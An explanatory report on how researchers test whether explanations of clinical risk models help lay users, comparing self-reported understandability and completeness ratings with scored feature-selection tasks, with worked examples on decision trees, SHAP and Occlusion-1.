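# How to evaluate whether explanations of clinical AI models help lay users: understandability ratings and correct feature selection

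## What does an explanation of a medical prediction show a patient?

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that takes several facts about a person and returns the probability that the person has a disease or will develop one. Patients can now use many of these models directly on public websites, and the prediction often comes with an explanation, which is a sentence, list or chart meant to show why the model gave that result. Researchers have two main ways to test whether such explanations help. They ask people how well they understand the explanation, or they set a task with right answers, such as ticking the features the model used, where a feature is a piece of information about the patient that the model takes as input, such as age or smoking. Knowing what an explanation contains helps to show why the two tests often disagree.

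### Clinical risk models and the people who read them

The field's reporting guideline, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate the chance that a condition is present, from prognostic models, which estimate the chance of a future event. Well-known examples include the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and the Gail model for breast cancer. Researchers publish thousands of new models a year. Many are regression equations with a dozen or so inputs, but more complex systems are entering routine care. In December 2026, the British Heart Foundation announced in *AI technology that predicts heart attacks approved for NHS use* that an AI for predicting heart attack risk up to a decade ahead had been approved for use in Britain's National Health Service.

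Two calculators recur in research on explanations. QCancer estimates a person's risk of various cancers from age, smoking, symptoms and similar facts. OPIS estimates the chance of a live birth after in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The user enters the woman's age, the length of infertility, any previous pregnancy and a few other details, and the OPIS website returns a curve of the cumulative chance over six treatment cycles, with a paragraph of text (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2025, *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction*).

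In this report, a lay user is a patient or member of the public with no training in medicine or AI. Lay users can be well educated. Of the eleven IVF patients in Sivaprasad and colleagues' survey, eight held a master's degree or doctorate, yet five scored below average or low on a numeracy test. In feedback that OPIS users left on the website, 22% of patients reported difficulty understanding the results, while none of the health professionals did.

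### One patient, one decision tree

The easiest model to explain is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a prediction. The following invented tree for heart disease uses five features.

- The patient smokes.
  - Blood pressure is high: **high risk**.
  - Blood pressure is normal.
    - The patient is 65 or over: **high risk**.
    - The patient is under 65: **low risk**.
- The patient does not smoke.
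  - The patient has diabetes.
    - Cholesterol is high: **high risk**.
    - Cholesterol is normal: **low risk**.
  - The patient does not have diabetes: **low risk**.

For example, Ruth is 68 and smokes. Her blood pressure and cholesterol are normal, and she does not have diabetes. She starts on the smoking branch, follows the branch for normal blood pressure, and is then classified as high-risk because of her age. The tree never uses her cholesterol or diabetes status.

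A local explanation covers one prediction for one patient. For a tree, the natural choice is the path:

> Ruth is at high risk of heart disease because she smokes, her blood pressure is normal and she is 65 or over.

A global explanation covers how the whole model decides, for any patient. One way to write it is to list every rule that ends in high risk and add the rule that applied:

> A patient is at high risk of heart disease if:
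> 1. the patient smokes and has high blood pressure; or
> 2. the patient smokes, has normal blood pressure and is 65 or over; or
> 3. the patient does not smoke, has diabetes and has high cholesterol.
>
> Ruth is at high risk because she fits rule 2.

Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) gave participants explanations in this form in their heart disease experiment, reported in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*. They left out the low-risk rules to save space, which loses little because there are only two possible results, so anyone who fits no high-risk rule is at low risk. They also point out that a bare list of the tree's features would count as a global explanation.

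The global explanation can also help a patient see how a change would affect her prediction. Suppose Ruth wants to know what the model would predict if she gave up smoking. The local explanation shows that her present rule would no longer apply, but not which rule would replace it, so she can't tell whether she would still be at high risk. The global explanation shows that the model predicts high risk for a non-smoker only if she has both diabetes and high cholesterol, and Ruth has neither. But Ruth has to read three rules instead of one, and the amount to read grows quickly with the size of the tree. The tree that Sivaprasad and colleagues first built from their full set of patient records had 19 end points, and they cut the data down to get trees with six to ten.

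There is something odd about Ruth's local explanation, though. It gives normal blood pressure as a reason for high risk. As a record of the path this is accurate, but it runs against what everybody believes about blood pressure. A rewritten version deals with the oddity:

> Ruth is at high risk of heart disease because she smokes and is 65 or over, even if her blood pressure is normal.

The last clause is a semifactual, an "even if" statement naming a fact that did not change the outcome. Sivaprasad and colleagues generated such clauses with a program that kept the rules ending in high risk, sorted them by statistical confidence and added words for probability. The program then moved any fact that pointed away from high risk to the end of its rule, after "even if", and joined the remaining facts with "and".

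Semifactuals in the research literature usually take a slightly different form, which imagines a change to the facts. *"Even if" Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023) gives the example of a trainee doctor who learns that a tumour would still need surgery even if it were half its size. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) defines a semifactual more strictly, as a plausible case that differs from the real one on a key feature, stays close to it on the others, and gets the same prediction. Ruth's clause states her actual blood pressure instead. It meets the same underlying condition, because under rule 1 a high reading would also have put her at high risk.

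Either form tends to make the named feature look less important. The 2023 survey by Aryal and Keane describes an experiment by McCloy and Byrne in which participants read about a man who had an allergic reaction to a dessert. They judged his choice of dessert to be less of a cause if they read that he would have reacted even if he had chosen another, and more of a cause if they read that he would have been fine if only he had chosen differently. For Ruth, the weaker impression is right in one sense, because her blood pressure made no difference to her result, but the tree did test it. So whether the model "used" blood pressure depends on what "used" means, which matters when researchers ask people to tick the features the model used.

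### Explanations made of numbers

Most risk models are not trees, so they have no path to read out. Researchers often explain them with feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. That contribution must be measured relative to some baseline. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) explained QCancer's predictions to lay people and medical students. Their explanations compared each patient with a healthy patient of the same sex, aged 40, who had a body mass index of 25, did not smoke and had no symptoms.

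Occlusion-1 is the simplest method. It resets one feature to its baseline value, leaves the rest alone, and records how far the prediction moves:

Occlusion-1 for feature *i* = f(x) − f(x with feature *i* at its baseline value)

Here f is the model and x is the patient. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) is the source of the name. It adapted a technique from image recognition, in which researchers cover part of a picture with a grey square and see how the output changes.

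SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Start from the baseline patient and switch the features to the real patient's values one at a time. Each switch moves the prediction by some amount, but the amount can depend on which features have already changed. SHAP therefore takes the average over every possible order. In the notation that Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use for this kind of attribution:

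φ(i) = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include *i*. There are d features in total and |S| in the set. The term v(S) is the prediction when the features in S have the patient's values and all others have baseline values. Lundberg and Lee's version averages over the possible values of the other features instead of fixing a baseline. The fraction with the factorials is the probability that, in a random order of all the features, exactly those in S come before *i*.

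A model with two features is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it predicts these invented risks of heart disease:

| | Normal blood pressure | High blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Does not smoke | 5% | 15% |
| Smokes | 10% | 40% |

The features interact, so smoking adds 5 percentage points to the predicted risk when blood pressure is normal and 25 when it is high. A smoker with high blood pressure has a predicted risk of 40%, compared with 5% for a baseline patient with neither feature.

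For Occlusion-1, resetting smoking moves the prediction from 40% to 15%, so smoking gets 25 points. Resetting blood pressure moves it from 40% to 10%, so blood pressure gets 30.

SHAP averages each feature's effect over the two orders in which the features can change, weighting both equally. Smoking adds 5 points if it changes first (from 5% to 10%) and 25 if it changes second (from 15% to 40%), an average of 15. Blood pressure adds 10 points if it changes first and 30 if it changes second, an average of 20.

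| | Smoking | Blood pressure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| SHAP | 15 | 20 | 35 |

The patient's risk is 35 points above the baseline. The SHAP numbers add up to exactly that, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. The Occlusion-1 numbers add up to 20 points more. Those 20 points are the interaction, meaning the extra risk from having both features together. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that Occlusion-1 always gives each feature the full value of every interaction it is part of, so here the 20 points are counted twice. SHAP gives ten of them to each feature. If the model had put the risk for a smoker with high blood pressure at 20%, there would be no interaction and the two methods would agree.

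Both sets of numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Occlusion-1 measures how far the prediction would fall if the patient didn't smoke, which is 25 points. SHAP's 15 points would mislead a patient who wanted to know that. SHAP instead divides the 35 extra points between the two features, which Occlusion-1 does not do. Both results also depend on the baseline. If the baseline patient also smoked, both methods would give smoking zero points and blood pressure 30.

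In a real calculator, the contributions can add up to far more than the predicted risk. One fictitious patient in Rago and colleagues' study, a 65-year-old woman who smokes heavily and has trouble swallowing, has a predicted risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer of 31.9%. Her Occlusion-1 explanation assigns 30.8 points to difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to age and 22.1 to indigestion, and the six figures shown sum to about 108. A lay reader who takes these figures as parts of the 31.9% risk will be confused.

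Occlusion-1 can also give zero credit to a feature that SHAP gives some credit. Suppose that in the earlier tree, high risk counts as 1 and low risk as 0, and that Ruth, a 68-year-old smoker, also has high blood pressure. The baseline patient is again a healthy non-smoker of 40. Resetting Ruth's blood pressure changes nothing, because a smoker of 68 is at high risk anyway. Resetting her age changes nothing either, because a smoker with high blood pressure is at high risk at any age. Occlusion-1 therefore gives all the credit to smoking, while SHAP gives smoking two thirds and the other two features one sixth each. The path through the tree includes smoking and blood pressure but not age.

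Faithful explanations of one prediction can therefore list different features, and which features "mattered" depends on the explanation chosen. For the original Ruth, with normal blood pressure, both attribution methods pick out smoking and age, the path contains three features, and the global explanation contains all five.

Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading an attribution as cause and effect. An attribution describes how the model's output depends on its inputs. Using it to describe what would happen if a person changed requires further assumptions, which researchers seldom state. Ruth's predicted risk falls when "smokes" becomes "does not smoke" because of how the tree is built, and this doesn't by itself show what would happen if she quit. An explanation drawn from the model also cannot cover factors the model leaves out, and patients often ask about these. One OPIS user with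 severe endometriosis wondered whether to rely on the result at all. Sivaprasad and colleagues explain that the modellers had data on endometriosis but dropped it because it did not significantly predict live birth, and the website does not mention this.

### Content and format

The content of an explanation is the information in it, such as the particular features, numbers or rules it includes. The format is how that information appears, for instance as a bar chart, a bulleted list or sentences. Rago and colleagues separated the two for Occlusion-1 by showing the same six figures either as coloured bars or as statements that a given symptom raised the risk by a certain amount relative to not having it. These two versions differ only in format, whereas a SHAP chart and an Occlusion-1 chart differ in content. If people prefer Occlusion-1 sentences to a SHAP chart, we can't tell whether they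 prefer the content or the format, because both differ.

In practice, an explanation's content and format are hard to separate completely. Rago and colleagues did not make a version of SHAP in sentences because they could not find wording that was both true to the averaging and simple enough to read. In the heart disease experiment, Sivaprasad and colleagues presented SHAP as a bulleted list of the features with scores above zero, in order of importance. This format also changed the content, because the list left out any feature that lowered the patient's risk.

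### Liking it, reading it, acting on it

Suppose Ruth receives the global explanation with its three rules. She may like it and find it clear and thorough, which a rating scale can record. Whether she reads it correctly is a separate question, which depends on what she concludes from it, such as that rule 2 is the one that applies to her, or that a non-smoker without diabetes is never at high risk in this model. A third question is whether the explanation improves what she does. She might give up smoking, raise with her doctor something the model ignores, or rely on the prediction when it is right and discount it when it is wrong.

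A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to another. Ruth could enjoy a fluent explanation but misread the "even if". She could follow every rule but find the explanation tediously long. She could also select the right features but not change her behaviour, having known for forty years that smoking was bad for her. Her understandability rating is her own opinion of how well she understood the explanation. A feature-selection task checks part of that understanding against an answer key. Neither measure records what she does afterwards.

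## What do ratings of understandability and completeness measure?

To rate how understandable an explanation is, a person reads it and then chooses how much they agree with a statement about it. In their heart disease experiment, Sivaprasad and colleagues had people rate each explanation on three statements, using a five-level scale. The understandability statement was "Based on the explanation I understand how the model would behave for another patient". The completeness statement was "This explanation helps me completely understand why the AI system made the prediction". The third statement was about length, and people who agreed with it found the explanation too wordy.

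### From an answer to a number

Researchers number the levels, usually from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", and average the numbers. To compare ratings with other measures, they can convert them to a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (rating − 1) / (number of levels − 1)

Subtracting 1 from a rating on a 1–5 scale and dividing by 4 turns a 4 into 0.75 and a neutral 3 into 0.5. Dividing the rating by 5 is simpler, but the resulting scale starts at 0.2 and has its midpoint at 0.6. An average of 0.6 is therefore mildly favourable under the first conversion and neutral under the second.

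Both conversions treat the levels as equally far apart, but people don't always use them that way. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, questioned crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) while developing a seven-level questionnaire. Some described themselves as neutral but chose 5, one level above the midpoint. The researchers then labeled every level, with "generally agree" for 5, for example, using labels that earlier research had found to be roughly evenly spaced.

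People also differ in how readily they agree with a statement, so one person's 3 and another's 4 may reflect the same experience. Sivaprasad and colleagues had each participant rate every type of explanation, which helps because each person's rating habits then affect all the types alike.

### One statement or several

Nobody can observe felt understanding directly, so a rating is only a sign of it. Schuff and colleagues point out that researchers can't estimate how good a sign it is when participants rate only a single statement. With several statements meant to capture the same thing, researchers can at least check whether people who agree with one also agree with the others.

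The usual summary of this check is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, for k statements with an average correlation of r between them, it is:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Schuff and colleagues' questionnaire has six statements with an average correlation of 0.804, which gives an alpha of 4.824 / 5.02, or 0.96. This is very high, but it only shows that people's answers to the six statements are correlated. Six paraphrases of "I liked it" would also have a high alpha without measuring understanding.

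A properly developed questionnaire therefore goes through more tests, as did the one in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024), which covers a person's whole interaction with an explainable AI (XAI) system. Experts first judged whether its statements covered the subject (content validity). A pilot study then tested whether answers to the different statements were consistent with each other, whether people gave similar answers a second time, and whether scores differed between experiences that ought to differ.

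### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) proposed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. They define satisfaction as "the degree to which users feel that they understand" the system. The scale therefore measures how well users feel they understand the system, and its designers never presented it as a test of what users know.

In the version in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), people rate their agreement with eight statements on a five-level scale. The first is "Based on the explanations, I understand how the trained model works". Others cover whether the explanations are satisfactory, contain enough detail, appear complete, show how to use the model, serve the person's goals and show how accurate the model is. The last is about judging when to trust the model and when not to.

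The eight ratings measure quite different things, and averaging them hides this. A patient who finds an explanation complete but useless can give it the same average score as one who finds it useful but incomplete.

The wording also changes from study to study. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), the last statement is about whether the explanation lets the person know "how trustworthy the learner is". That is a weaker claim than that the person knows when to trust the model. A patient who learns that a model is right 80% of the time knows how trustworthy it is overall, but can't tell whether its prediction for her is wrong.

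As for validation, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that Hoffman and colleagues calculated a content validity ratio for nine candidate questions. In the standard method, each expert on a panel marks a question as essential or not, and the ratio is:

content validity ratio = (experts who say "essential" − half the panel) / half the panel

If nine of ten experts call a question essential, the ratio is (9 − 5) / 5 = 0.8. If only five do, it is zero. A high ratio supports the choice of questions. But because it comes from experts reading a questionnaire, it can't show how patients will interpret the questions or whether the patients who agree have understood anything. *Beyond Satisfaction* also cites a review by Lopes and colleagues, who consider satisfaction ratings more useful from experts than from lay people, whose satisfaction may not reflect an explanation's quality.

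### The System Causability Scale

Holzinger and colleagues designed the System Causability Scale as a quick check on whether an explanation suits its purpose (*Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, 2019). They modelled it on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire from the 1990s that its author called "quick and dirty". The new scale also has ten items, including "I did not need support to understand the explanations" and "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality".

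Several items suit a doctor better than a patient. One is about whether the data included all the relevant known causal factors, which a lay user cannot judge. Another is about understanding the explanations "within the context of my work". Others measure something other than the respondent's own understanding, such as whether most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly.

The original paper illustrates the scale with one hospital doctor's ratings of the Framingham risk tool, which show how the scoring works but can't validate the scale. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) criticizes the scale more broadly for being built, like its usability predecessor, for brevity rather than absolute validity. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025) have since made some checks. In *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*,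 they translated the scale into Italian and back, had its content validity assessed, and interviewed representative users about the questions.

Researchers do use the scale with lay people. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave it to 12 clinicians with expertise in skin disease and to 104 people who had played blackjack with an AI adviser. They treated 0.68 out of 1 as an average score. This matches the familiar average of 68 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, but there is no obvious reason to expect explanations to have the same average score as software usability.

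### A scale for perceived predictability

Schuff and colleagues studied a narrower question more carefully. Their scale measures how well people feel they can predict what a system will do, which is similar to the "another patient" statement in the heart disease experiment. One of the scale's six items is "I can tell which responses the system will likely give".

They began by asking 40 crowdworkers what it means to understand an AI system or to feel able to predict it. From the answers and from theories of uncertainty they wrote 60 candidate statements, which they then cut down in stages:

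| Stage | People | Statements left |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of relevance and clarity | 6 researchers | 40 |
| First round of written interviews | 20 crowdworkers | 16 |
| Second round | 5 crowdworkers | 12 |
| Trial with an invented AI system | 200 crowdworkers | 6 |

In the interviews, people rephrased each statement and explained how they chose their answer, which revealed statements that they interpreted differently than the researchers did. The trial used an imaginary system that sorted coloured shapes into class A or class B. Its five versions differed in how many examples people saw and how consistent the system was. As expected, ratings were generally higher for the more predictable versions. The differences were statistically significant in six of the ten comparisons between versions, and the other four were between versions that differed less.

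The researchers chose shapes so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge, but with heart disease, nearly everyone has views about smoking before reading any explanation. Their second study used restaurant reviews, where people also have expectations, and the ratings stayed level even when the system behaved more randomly. A scale that passes its tests in one setting can therefore be much less sensitive in another.

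### What health researchers actually ask

Few studies are this careful. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) analysed 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from working AI systems. Understanding was the most common measure, used in 33 studies. Seventeen of these relied on self-report alone. Only two used questionnaires to test how people thought the model worked, and one more asked qualitative questions about this. The two questionnaire studies were the heart disease experiment and a study by Srivastava and colleagues, which tested what people remembered and understood after talking to a chatbot about the causes of cancer.

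These counts mostly describe research with professionals. In 75 of the 82 studies, the main participants had formal medical knowledge, and only three studies looked at how people with a particular health condition dealt with explanations. The reviewers also excluded 18 papers because the participants lacked relevant knowledge, for example people without medical training who evaluated a breast cancer prediction. The review therefore probably misses some studies of lay users, and we can't use its figures to estimate how common self-report is in such studies.

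Most of the studies used their own questionnaires, and almost none reused questions from an earlier study. Some that used a standard scale reported the answers to each question instead of the overall score. The difference between an average of 4.1 in one study and 3.7 in another may therefore be due only to different questions.

### Clear text or a predictable model?

The variation matters more because the statements don't all mean roughly the same thing. The appendix to the review quotes many items, including one from Khodabandehloo and colleagues, who studied a system for spotting cognitive decline, and one from Wysocki and colleagues, who studied a clinical decision tool called CORONET. A more recent item comes from *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), which tested whether written explanations help people to read AI charts.

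| Statement | Used by | What the person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Explanations are easily understandable" | Khodabandehloo and colleagues | The clarity of the explanation |
| "This explanation helps me completely understand why the AI system made the prediction" | Sivaprasad and colleagues | The reasons for one prediction |
| "I understand how the model works" | Truss and colleagues | The model in general |
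| "Based on the explanation I understand how the model would behave for another patient" | Sivaprasad and colleagues | Predictions for new cases |
| "I understand when and why CORONET may provide the wrong recommendation in some cases" | Wysocki and colleagues | The model's mistakes |

Ruth's local explanation cites her smoking, her normal blood pressure and her age. She might find it perfectly clear and agree strongly with the first statement. But if her neighbour has never smoked and has diabetes, she can't work out what the model would predict for him, because her explanation doesn't mention diabetes. If she thinks carefully about this, she should disagree with the fourth statement, even if she understood every word of the explanation.

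The global explanation does cover the neighbour, because one of its rules is for non-smokers with diabetes. The "another patient" statement therefore favours global explanations, because it measures something that local explanations are not meant to provide. A statement about clarity could easily favour local explanations, since one short sentence is easier to read than three rules. When researchers compare the two kinds of explanation with a single rating, the wording of the statement partly determines which kind scores higher.

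A low rating on the "another patient" statement is also ambiguous, because the rater may not have understood the explanation, or may have understood it well enough to see its limits.

People may not read rating statements closely. In Truss and colleagues' study, participants rated the statement "I understand how the model works" for several charts. A chart that explained a single patient's predicted mortality risk averaged 3.90 out of 5, and a chart that ranked the importance of the features across a whole credit risk model averaged 3.88. The first chart shows much less of how its model works in general, but participants felt they understood the two models about equally well. The comparison is rough because the charts also differed in subject and design, but it suggests that many people treat such a statement as a general question about whether the chart made sense.

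For this reason, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues separate understanding an explanation from understanding the model's behaviour. Their example is a study by Morais and colleagues in which most of the medical experts found the charts easy to interpret and could identify the more and less influential features, but the explanations did not convey how the system had reached its diagnosis. Evidence that people understand an explanation is therefore not enough to show that they understand the model's behaviour.

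### Felt completeness and actual completeness

The word "complete" causes a similar problem. In the framework of Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, an explanation is complete if it contains all the causes that the model used to generate the prediction. Completeness in this sense depends on the explanation and the model, not on who is reading. Only three of the 82 studies dealt with it.

A completeness rating, unlike an understandability rating, measures whether the reader feels that anything is missing. But the reviewers classify both the completeness and understandability statements in the heart disease experiment as measures of understanding of the model's behaviour. The wording supports this classification, since the completeness statement is about understanding "why" and never mentions missing information. Disagreement with it is also hard to interpret, because someone could disagree that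 the explanation "helps me completely understand" either because it didn't help or because it helped only in part.

An explanation can feel more or less complete than it is. Ruth's local explanation is a complete record of her path through the tree because it includes every test on that path. She may still feel that it leaves a lot out, such as why the cutoff is 65 or why it doesn't mention her cholesterol, which her doctor often brings up. The IVF patient who asked about endometriosis had a similar complaint.

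An explanation can also feel complete while leaving out something that affected the prediction. The SHAP lists in the heart disease experiment contained only features that raised the risk. A patient whose low cholesterol had lowered her predicted risk would see no sign of the omission, because she wouldn't know how the model had made its prediction. Lay users can't check an explanation against the model, so their completeness ratings are useful evidence about the questions they still have. To establish whether the explanation is complete, researchers have to compare it with the model.

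### What ratings are good for

Ratings are still useful because asking patients is the most direct way to learn whether they find an explanation confusing, tedious or off-putting. These reactions matter because a patient who gives up halfway through a list of rules won't benefit from its accuracy. Ratings of the statement about wordiness in the heart disease experiment can show this kind of annoyance, and many of the studies in the review asked whether people would be willing to use the system in future.

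Feelings can also affect what people do next. Schuff and colleagues cite research by Deslauriers and colleagues that compared ordinary university lectures with classes in which students worked actively on problems. The active students learned more but felt they had learned less, apparently because they mistook the extra effort for a lack of progress. That feeling could put students off a better way of teaching, and a test of knowledge alone would not have detected it. A demanding but accurate medical explanation could easily cause the same problem.

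Ratings can also help before a study begins. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* presents a scale for rating how understandable individual features are, so that designers can adapt an explanation to its audience in advance. For example, one of the global explanations in the heart disease experiment referred to HDL cholesterol, a term that many patients would probably not recognise. Designers could learn this from a few ratings before running a trial.

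Ratings are also easy to collect because they need no answer key, and the same statement works for a chart, a list or a paragraph. For example, in Truss and colleagues' study, 128 online participants looked at charts from seven AI systems. Two of the systems were medical, one estimating heart attack risk and the other mortality risk. Each person saw every chart twice, once alone and once with an explanation written by a language model. Half the design used the opposite order, so that practice would not favour either version. After each chart, participants rated the statement "I understand how the model works".

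The average rating rose from 3.61 without the text to 3.96 with it (from 0.65 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1). Ratings rose for all seven charts, by 0.19 to 0.53 points. The rise was about the same among the 75 participants who passed every attention check, and similar in a separate group of 63 people who read texts from an older language model. In written comments, 85 of the 128 participants mentioned understanding or clarity, and seven expressed scepticism or reported no change.

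This is good evidence that the texts made people feel they understood more, and designers could reasonably use it when deciding whether to add such texts. It applies less clearly to ordinary patients, because 59% of participants said they used explainable AI tools at least weekly. It also can't show that anyone understood more, because, as Truss and colleagues acknowledge, they did not measure people's mental models objectively. Participants also saw each chart with and without a text, so they may have guessed which version the researchers expected them to prefer.

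The texts also give a reason for caution. The largest rise was for a system that finds faults in circuit boards. Its text explained what the colours on the chart meant, which should help anyone to read it, but it also reported that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. That result gives readers a reason to think well of the system without explaining how the model works. A single agreement rating can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the favourable result.

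## How is correct feature selection scored?

In a feature-selection task, people tick the features they think the model used, and researchers compare the ticks with an answer key. In the heart disease experiment by Sivaprasad and colleagues, participants did this task twice for each patient. On the first page, they saw the patient's details and ticked the features they thought would help the AI system reach a decision. On the second, they saw the system's prediction with an explanation and chose again from the same 11 features, four of which concerned cholesterol or other blood fats.

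The first set of ticks therefore records what a person already believes about heart disease and AI. The second should also reflect what they took from the explanation.

### Two formulas

Researchers can write each set of ticks as a row of ones and zeros, with 1 for a ticked feature and 0 for an unticked one. Let U be the list from before the explanation, V the list from after it, C the answer key and N the number of features. Sivaprasad and colleagues then calculate two scores:

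change in mental model = d(U, V) / N

error in understanding = d(V, C) / N

Here d is the number of features on which two lists differ (the Hamming distance), and a mental model is a person's idea of how the system works. Both scores range from 0, when the lists are identical, to 1, when they differ on every feature.

Suppose a participant called Tom reads about Ruth, the 68-year-old smoker, and then sees the global explanation with its three rules. The key contains all five features in the tree.

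| Feature | Before (U) | After (V) | Key (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gender | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Body mass index (BMI) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cholesterol | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| HDL cholesterol | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Triglycerides | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio of total to HDL cholesterol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood pressure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Smoking | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drinking | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After reading the rules, Tom drops BMI, which no rule mentions, and adds diabetes, which one rule mentions. But he also drops blood pressure, because Ruth's is normal, and he ticks HDL cholesterol when he should have ticked cholesterol. His two lists differ on four features, so his change in mental model is 4/11, or 0.36. His second list differs from the key on three features, so his error in understanding is 3/11, or 0.27.

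Tom's first list also differed from the key on three features (BMI, diabetes and cholesterol), so he changed his mind about four features and ended up no closer to the key. The change score doesn't measure whether answers moved toward the key, so a large change may be learning or confusion. To find out whether people's answers improved, researchers also need the error of the first list, d(U, C)/N. Subtracting the later error from this gives the improvement, which is zero for Tom.

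### What the error score hides

The error score depends on the length of the key. If the key has four features, a participant who finds 80% of the correct features on average and never ticks a wrong one misses 0.8 of a feature, for an expected error of 0.8/11, or 0.07. If the key has seven, she misses 1.4, for an expected error of 0.13. Her error nearly doubles even though she is equally good at the task. This matters for comparing local with global explanations, because a global explanation usually mentions more features. The published error counts from the heart disease experiment imply keys of about four to seven features, with the longest for the global explanations.

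The length of the tick list also affects the error. If the list had 11 more features that Tom left blank and the tree didn't use, his error would fall from 0.27 to 0.14, although he would know no more about the tree.

A person can also get a respectable score without reading anything. If the key has four features, someone who ticks nothing has an error of 4/11, or 0.36, because the seven blank boxes outside the key all count as correct. If the key has seven, ticking nothing gives 0.64, and ticking everything gives 0.36. Flipping a coin for each box gives 0.50 on average with either key. An error of 0.36 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length of the key and how many boxes people ticked.

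The score also adds omissions (features in the key left unticked) to false alarms (ticked features that are not in the key). Suppose two more people see Ruth's global explanation. Maya ticks only smoking and age, so she makes three omissions. Ben ticks all five correct features but adds BMI, HDL cholesterol and drinking, so he makes three false alarms. Both have the same error as Tom, 0.27, but different misconceptions. Maya may think diabetes can't affect anybody's prediction. Ben may expect the model to predict a lower risk for a patient who drinks less.

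Tom made two omissions and one false alarm, but two of these three errors came from one slip. He ticked HDL cholesterol instead of cholesterol, so he left out a correct feature and added a wrong one. Overlooking cholesterol completely would have counted as only one error. A person who noticed that some kind of cholesterol mattered therefore scores worse than one who didn't notice it at all.

### Scores that separate the errors

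Four simple rates keep omissions and false alarms apart:

- **Recall** is the share of the features in the key that the person ticked.
- **Omission rate** is the share of the features in the key that the person missed, or 1 minus recall.
- **False-alarm rate** is the share of the features outside the key that the person ticked.
- **Precision** is the share of the person's ticks that are in the key.

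Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, describe how researchers use precision and recall to compare an explanation with the part of the data known to determine the outcome. The same arithmetic works for comparing a person's ticks with a key. There are five features in Ruth's key and six outside it, which gives these results:

| Score | Tom | Maya | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
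| Error in understanding | 3/11 = 0.27 | 3/11 = 0.27 | 3/11 = 0.27 |
| Recall | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Omission rate | 2/5 = 0.40 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0/5 = 0.00 |
| False-alarm rate | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0/6 = 0.00 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Precision | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| Recall minus false-alarm rate | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Recall and precision are each easy to inflate. Ticking every box guarantees a recall of 1, and ticking only one obvious feature, such as smoking, will usually give a precision of 1. Researchers therefore need to report both or use a score that corrects for chance.

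The simplest such score is recall minus the false-alarm rate, known as Youden's index in diagnostic testing. A person who ticks boxes at random will tick about the same share of correct features as of incorrect ones, and so score about zero. Ticking nothing or ticking everything scores exactly zero, and a perfect list scores 1. A person who finds 80% of the correct features on average and adds no wrong ones has an expected score of 0.80, whether the key has four features or seven.

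Signal detection theory offers another correction. Psychologists developed it for tasks such as hearing a faint tone, where some people say "yes" much more readily than others. It separates this readiness from the ability to tell when the tone is there:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Tom's d′ is 0.25 − (−0.97), or 1.22, where zero would mean he couldn't tell correct features from wrong ones. But d′ doesn't work for Maya or Ben, because z is infinite when a rate is exactly 0 or 1. Researchers can adjust the counts slightly to avoid this, but with only five or six features, the result then depends a good deal on the adjustment. The score is more useful when each person has done the task for many patients.

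All these scores treat the features as equally important. Sivaprasad and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no ticks can't capture relative importance, although their SHAP list did run from the most important feature to the least. With an explanation like that, researchers could ask people to put the features in order and calculate the rank agreement. One common measure is Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

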